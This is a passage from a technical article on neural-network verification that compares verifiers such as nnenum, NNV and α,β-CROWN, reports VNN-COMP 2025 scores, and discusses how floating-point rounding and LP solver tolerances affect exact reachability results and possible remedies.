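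König's main conclusion is that verifiers complement one another. Together, the five tools solved 1,913 problems on the digits, but only 42 of them were solved by all five. nnenum solved 18 problems that the other four did not, and each of those four also solved between 16 and 26 that no other tool did. Running VeriNet and nnenum for half an hour each would have solved 1,817 problems, compared with 1,799 for a full hour of VeriNet.

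That gain of 18 problems is small, so the two tools solve mostly the same problems. Software limits also explain some of the differences between tools. For example, Neurify couldn't read many of the digit networks because it uses a different image format. Even so, if one verifier fails on a problem, a different kind may succeed, and trying it can be more useful than running the first one longer.

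GPU tools solved more problems overall. α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the digit problems. On the photographs, BaDNB, another branch-and-bound tool, solved 2,332 and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. GPUs cost more, so König also compared the tools at equal cost, using cloud prices to give the GPU tools about one forty-seventh of the time. The GPU tools were often still the most economical choice. But across nine sizes of pixel change, Marabou, which uses only a CPU, solved the most digit problems that no other tool solved.

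### Where the tools stand in competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs the tools on shared benchmarks each year. In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. Kaulen and colleagues then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 1,600.

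| Tool | Score | Benchmarks entered | Reported safe | Violations found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 16 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 16 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 15 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 14 | 926 | 946 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 15 | 747 | 354 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 11 | 810 | 786 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 9 | 1,122 | 317 | 1,439 |

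The benchmark counts come from the organisers and don't always match the teams' lists. For example, CORA's team lists only nine benchmarks. SobolBox samples inputs and reports "safe" when it finds no violation, so its safe verdicts are not proofs. It gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked the required counterexample.

α,β-CROWN solved more than twice as many instances as NNV and about 1.6 times as many as nnenum. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have converged on one design, which combines linear bounds computed on a GPU with branch and bound. NeuralSAT, in second place, adds the SMT technique of recording contradictions to bounds from over-approximation.

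NNV finished ahead of nnenum only because it entered more benchmarks. nnenum averaged 67 points per benchmark entered, compared with 53 for NNV, and solved almost 500 more instances without using a GPU. The largest difference was in violations, where nnenum found 786 and NNV found 354, probably because NNV looks for counterexamples by running a fixed number of sample inputs, whereas nnenum can use adversarial attacks. Under an alternative scoring that accepted counterexamples with a rounding error of up to one millionth, nnenum finished ahead with 740.8 points to NNV's 697.3.

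These scores are weak evidence of how exact propagation performs on its own, because both entries mix exact and approximate analysis. NNV used exact sets only if its faster analyses failed and the network was small enough, and it used its probabilistic mode on some large networks.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Only five of the 16 use only networks with six or fewer inputs, and several involve images with thousands of inputs. Each instance requires a yes-or-no answer, with one counterexample if the answer is no. A tool gets no credit for computing the complete set of unsafe inputs or a reachable set that engineers can reuse.

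The table is current as of July 2025. The competition, VNN-COMP, has since held its 2026 edition, scheduled for 24 and 25 July in Lisbon. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers again ran all the tools themselves on Amazon's cloud, using standard formats for networks and properties.

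### Choosing a method for a given problem

Set propagation works well for networks with few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of sensors. The LPs stay small, and the input set often intersects few enough linear regions that the method can visit them all. The result on property 9 suggests that set propagation does especially well when the unsafe outputs lie close to the reachable ones, because a solver's bounds then rule out little of the search space.

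It also gains when several properties concern the same input set. As Tran and colleagues point out, the program computes the reachable set once and checks it against each property, whereas Reluplex has to start again every time. If a full run takes time $T$, of which checking takes 5% as in their 2019 tests, then $k$ properties take roughly

$$0.95\,T + 0.05\,k\,T.$$

On a single core, checking one property of network 2-8 takes 790 seconds with star sets and 653 with Reluplex. Two properties would take about 830 seconds with star sets, because the reachable set can be reused, and 1,306 with Reluplex if the second were as hard as the first. The same calculation with the 2020 totals for property 3 suggests that exact star sets would overtake ReluVal at the fourth property. These figures are rough because the share of time spent on checking varies with the program and the number of unsafe polytopes.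 Reuse is also limited in the standard benchmark, since only the first two of ACAS Xu properties 1 to 4 have the same inputs.

Set propagation is also a good choice for an engineer who wants to find every violation. A solver returns one unsafe input, and excluding that point and searching again would never finish, because there are usually infinitely many others nearby. It is better to take the path of each violation, compute all the unsafe inputs on it with linear inequalities, and exclude the whole path from the next search. This takes one search per unsafe path, plus a final one to show that no others remain. For the made-up property on network 2-8, which 60 of the 421 pieces violate, it would take 61 searches. This could be faster than full enumeration if only a few paths out of millions were unsafe, but with many unsafe paths the repeated searches would probably take longer.

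For a single question about a network with many inputs, a branch-and-bound solver is usually better. It can use one bound to discard a region containing thousands of pieces, run on a GPU, and stop at the first violation. A solver is also usually better for small networks when the unsafe outputs are far away, as in property 1. Exact propagation remains practical for image networks if the input set is so small that few neurons switch, as in NNV's tests on VGG16 and VGG19.

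Neither method is likely to list every unsafe input of a large image classifier when all the pixels can change substantially. Set propagation would have too many paths to enumerate, and a solver that excluded one path at a time would still have to find each unsafe one. The inner and outer approximations that INVPROP and PREMAP compute are more realistic for such problems.

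## How exact is the answer in floating-point arithmetic?

Exact reachability methods are exact over the real numbers, but not in floating-point arithmetic. The program that computes the reachable set rounds, so its result can differ slightly from the exact set. The deployed network also rounds, so even a perfectly computed set would be the reachable set of a slightly different function from the one in use.

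Double precision, the usual format for LP solvers, keeps 53 binary digits, and one operation has a relative error of up to about $10^{-16}$. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, with an error of up to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. Two computers that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same weights.

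### How a branch disappears

LP solvers also have tolerances, which are usually much larger than the rounding errors. A solver accepts a point that violates an inequality by less than its feasibility tolerance. It stops when no move improves the objective at a rate above its optimality tolerance. Common defaults for both are $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$.

The feasibility tolerance slightly enlarges the set, so a computed minimum can be too low. The program may then split a set unnecessarily. The optimality tolerance can have the opposite effect. Suppose $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 and a neuron receives

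$$z = 10^{-7}x_1 + 0.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The true minimum is $-0.5 \times 10^{-7}$, at $x_1 = -1$. A solver with an optimality tolerance of $10^{-6}$ may treat the slope of $10^{-7}$ as zero, stop at $x_1 = 1$ and report a minimum of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The program would then classify the neuron as always on and skip the case where it is off, which covers all inputs with $x_1 < -0.5$, a quarter of the range.

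The program keeps those inputs in the set but applies the wrong affine map to them. The neuron should output 0 for them, but the program passes on values as low as $-0.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the later layers multiply a difference by at most $K$, the final outputs are wrong by at most $0.5K \times 10^{-7}$. With moderate weights, this error matters only when the property almost fails. The error would be much larger for a neuron with the sign function, because its output would be 1 instead of −1 on the whole quarter.

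Wrongly discarding a set as empty is worse. If a program split on this neuron and then dropped the set where the neuron is off, it would lose a quarter of the inputs, along with the other neurons' outputs on them.

### Thin pieces and shared boundaries

When two neurons switch along almost the same hyperplane, the region between their hyperplanes is very thin. This happens when NNEquiv compares two nearly identical networks. Suppose such a region is given by $z \ge 0$ and $z \le 10^{-8}$. A solver with a tolerance of $10^{-7}$ can't distinguish it from the empty set given by $z \ge 0$ and $z \le -10^{-8}$, because it accepts $z = 0$ in both cases.

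The corners of thin regions are also unreliable. The lines $x_2 = 0$ and $x_2 = 10^{-8}x_1$ cross at $x_1 = 0$. Raising the second line by $10^{-8}$ moves the crossing to $x_1 = -1$.

Pieces of the reachable set that a ReLU flattens cause fewer numerical problems for star sets, because the LPs are solved over the star's coefficients, and the linear region keeps its full width in coefficient space.

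LP solvers normally work with non-strict inequalities, so inputs with $z = 0$ belong to both halves of a split, which is harmless for a ReLU. Replacing $z < 0$ with $z \le -10^{-6}$ would avoid the overlap but leave inputs with $-10^{-6} < z < 0$ in neither half.

The shared boundary can change the number of pieces. On the input square, a neuron's input $z = x_1 + x_2 + 2$ has a minimum of exactly 0, at the corner $(-1, -1)$. The baseline version of nnenum checks whether $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 0$ each have a solution, so it would make that corner a separate piece. The version that Bak and colleagues built next computes the minimum, which is zero, and leaves the set whole. Both are correct over the real numbers, but in floating point the computed minimum may fall slightly above or below zero. nnenum and NNV both counted 338,600 paths for property 9, so such cases were either rare there or handled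 the same way by both programs.

The same problem can occur at a property's threshold. The example network's highest output is exactly 2, so the network is safe if only outputs above 2 are unsafe, but not if an output of exactly 2 is also unsafe. A solver with a tolerance can't reliably tell these two properties apart.

### What the tools leave out

Bak and colleagues acknowledge that their 2020 method doesn't account for rounding errors, mainly because they had no fast LP solver that rounded outward. Outward rounding rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the true value always lies between them. The researchers note that Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV also use numerical LP solving.

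They say that some tools based on intervals or zonotopes handle rounding correctly. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) are more sceptical in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, pointing out that ReluVal is meant to compute reliable bounds but uses ordinary floating point for the coefficients of its linear expressions.

Floating-point error does cause complete verifiers to make mistakes. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, cite earlier reports of occasional wrong results from Reluplex and from MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They also found images for which MIPVerify had certified a trained classifier's answer, but the running network gave a different one. They found such images for all five ways of running the network that they tried, on CPUs and GPUs. Zombori and colleagues showed that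 a network designed to mislead the verifier can behave completely differently from its verified behaviour, even far from any decision boundary.

Neither experiment tested a star-set tool, and both were designed to find failures, so they don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The risk is lower for a company checking its own network than for a certifier checking a network from a stranger.

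Exact methods are especially vulnerable to floating-point error because they leave no margin for it. Jia and Rinard compared MIPVerify with CROWN, which over-approximates. CROWN proved 29 of 32 ordinary test images robust, but none of the versions the researchers had adjusted to lie at the edge of robustness. MIPVerify certified all of the adjusted versions. CROWN's looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin, although a specially built network could also cause CROWN to give a wrong answer.

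There is good evidence that the verdicts for ACAS Xu are right. In the 2025 competition, nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN each found 139 of the 186 instances safe and the other 47 unsafe. PyRAT, whose developers say it accounts for floating-point errors, also proved 139 safe, and no other tool's counterexample contradicted it, so these must be the same 139. This is evidence for nnenum's yes-or-no answers, but not for the shape of any reachable set.

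### Two scorings of the 2025 competition

Kaulen and colleagues checked each reported violation by rerunning its input through the network with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks. They found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so it could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They hadn't noticed this problem in earlier years.

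They therefore scored the results twice. With zero tolerance, the output had to violate the property when they ran the input again. The alternative also accepted outputs that missed a violation by up to $10^{-6}$. The choice affected how many incorrect results, including missing counterexamples, they charged to each tool in the regular track:

| Tool | Zero tolerance | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
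| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

All 19 of NNV's penalties came from one benchmark, 200 robustness problems on classifiers of small colour photographs. With zero tolerance, NNV's 190 safe verdicts gave it the best score on this benchmark. With the nonzero tolerance, the penalties reduced that score to zero, which put NNV behind nnenum overall. nnenum's verdicts counted the same in both scorings.

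The absence of charges at zero tolerance doesn't show that NNV's answers were right. NNV gave safe verdicts on 190 of the 200 problems, and α,β-CROWN received credit for violations on 29, so at least 19 problems counted as both safe and unsafe. The benchmark's designers also deliberately kept known violations in about 18% of the problems, or roughly 36, but NNV left only ten without a safe verdict.

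Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, confirms that the zero-tolerance scoring missed errors. Each of its 50 problems has a hidden violation, yet this scoring credited CORA with 18 safe verdicts and NeuralSAT with 12. With the tolerance, the errors counted against them rose by exactly 18 and 12.

NNV's errors probably didn't come from rounding in exact star-set computation, because exact splitting is impractical for these classifiers, which have 3,072 inputs and at least 17 convolutional layers. NNV's probabilistic mode may be the source, but Kaulen and colleagues don't say which mode produced the 19 verdicts.

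The tolerance can also lead to a penalty for a correct answer, because an output that misses the unsafe set by a millionth is still safe. PyRAT's two penalties may be cases of this.

nnenum's clean record means that no other tool produced an accepted counterexample to any of its 810 safe verdicts. A wrong verdict would go unnoticed if every tool missed the violation, and nnenum didn't enter the photograph benchmark or SoundnessBench. It did answer 44 problems on a benchmark whose creator knew the solutions in advance, without an error.

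### Remedies and their costs

Rerunning a counterexample on the real network takes almost no time and confirms an "unsafe" verdict for that hardware and software, but it can't confirm a "safe" verdict. A counterexample is more likely to work on other machines if its output lies well inside the unsafe set. If outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe in the example network, an LP solver might return the input $(0.75, 0)$, whose output is exactly 1.5. One more LP that maximises the output on the same path can find $(1, 0)$, whose output is 2.

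Adding a safety margin also takes little extra computation. For example, to show that outputs stay below 3, an engineer might prove that they stay below 2.9. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin alone guarantees nothing, because nobody has bounded the verifier's numerical error. Scaling up a network's scores also makes a fixed margin less meaningful.

A margin can still cover the deployed network's rounding error if that error has a proven bound. For a sum of 50 products in single precision, the error is at most about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. Applying such bounds layer by layer gives a bound on the output error. They don't apply to some faster convolution algorithms or to hardware with lower precision. The necessary margin may be easy to find in ACAS Xu property 1, because the unsafe set is distant, but properties that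 compare two scores can leave much less room.

Outward rounding protects against errors in the verifier itself. A program doesn't need a special LP solver for this, because it can check an ordinary solver's answer. Suppose it needs a lower bound on $V_i\alpha$, where $C\alpha \le d$ and each coefficient $\alpha_j$ lies between $p_j$ and $q_j$. For any list of multipliers $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$V_i\alpha \;\ge\; \sum_j \min(p_j r_j,\, q_j r_j) - \lambda^\top d, \qquad r = V_i + \lambda^\top C.$$

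The solver supplies multipliers that make the bound tight, but the bound is valid even if they are slightly wrong. The program only has to round down when it evaluates the right-hand side. In the earlier example, the limits on $x_1$ alone give the correct minimum of $-0.5 \times 10^{-7}$, so the program would split the set.

For an ACAS Xu star set with 310 inequalities, this check takes fewer than 2,000 multiplications. However, $V_i$, $C$ and $d$ also contain rounding errors from earlier layers, so the program has to store their entries as intervals. The resulting sets are very tight over-approximations, and the verifier may have to return "unknown" when the outputs are extremely close to the unsafe set.

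Rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction. Converting the weights loses nothing, since every floating-point number is a fraction, but the fractions get longer during the computation. A product of seven single-precision weights, one from each affine layer of an ACAS Xu network, can need 168 binary digits, and solving LPs makes the numbers longer still. Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough for neural networks. They add that the program would also have to calculate all the neuron bounds exactly, and that the proof would apply only to a network that itself runs in exact arithmetic, which common software doesn't offer.

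Exact arithmetic may be more practical for checking a proof than for finding one. A verifier could save its splits and multipliers, and a small separate program could check them using exact fractions. Kaulen and colleagues list such proofs of safe verdicts as a long-term goal for the competition.

Zombori and colleagues suggest making very small changes to a network's weights if someone may have designed it to mislead a verifier. This defeats their own construction, but they expect that other constructions are possible.

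Quantised networks can remove the difference between the network that is verified and the one that runs. They restrict weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so a computer can use integer arithmetic and get the same sum whatever order it adds the numbers in. But rounding a neuron's value to the nearest step turns its activation function into a staircase. An exact star-set method would then need a separate case for each stair in the neuron's input range, which could produce far more pieces than the two that a ReLU needs.
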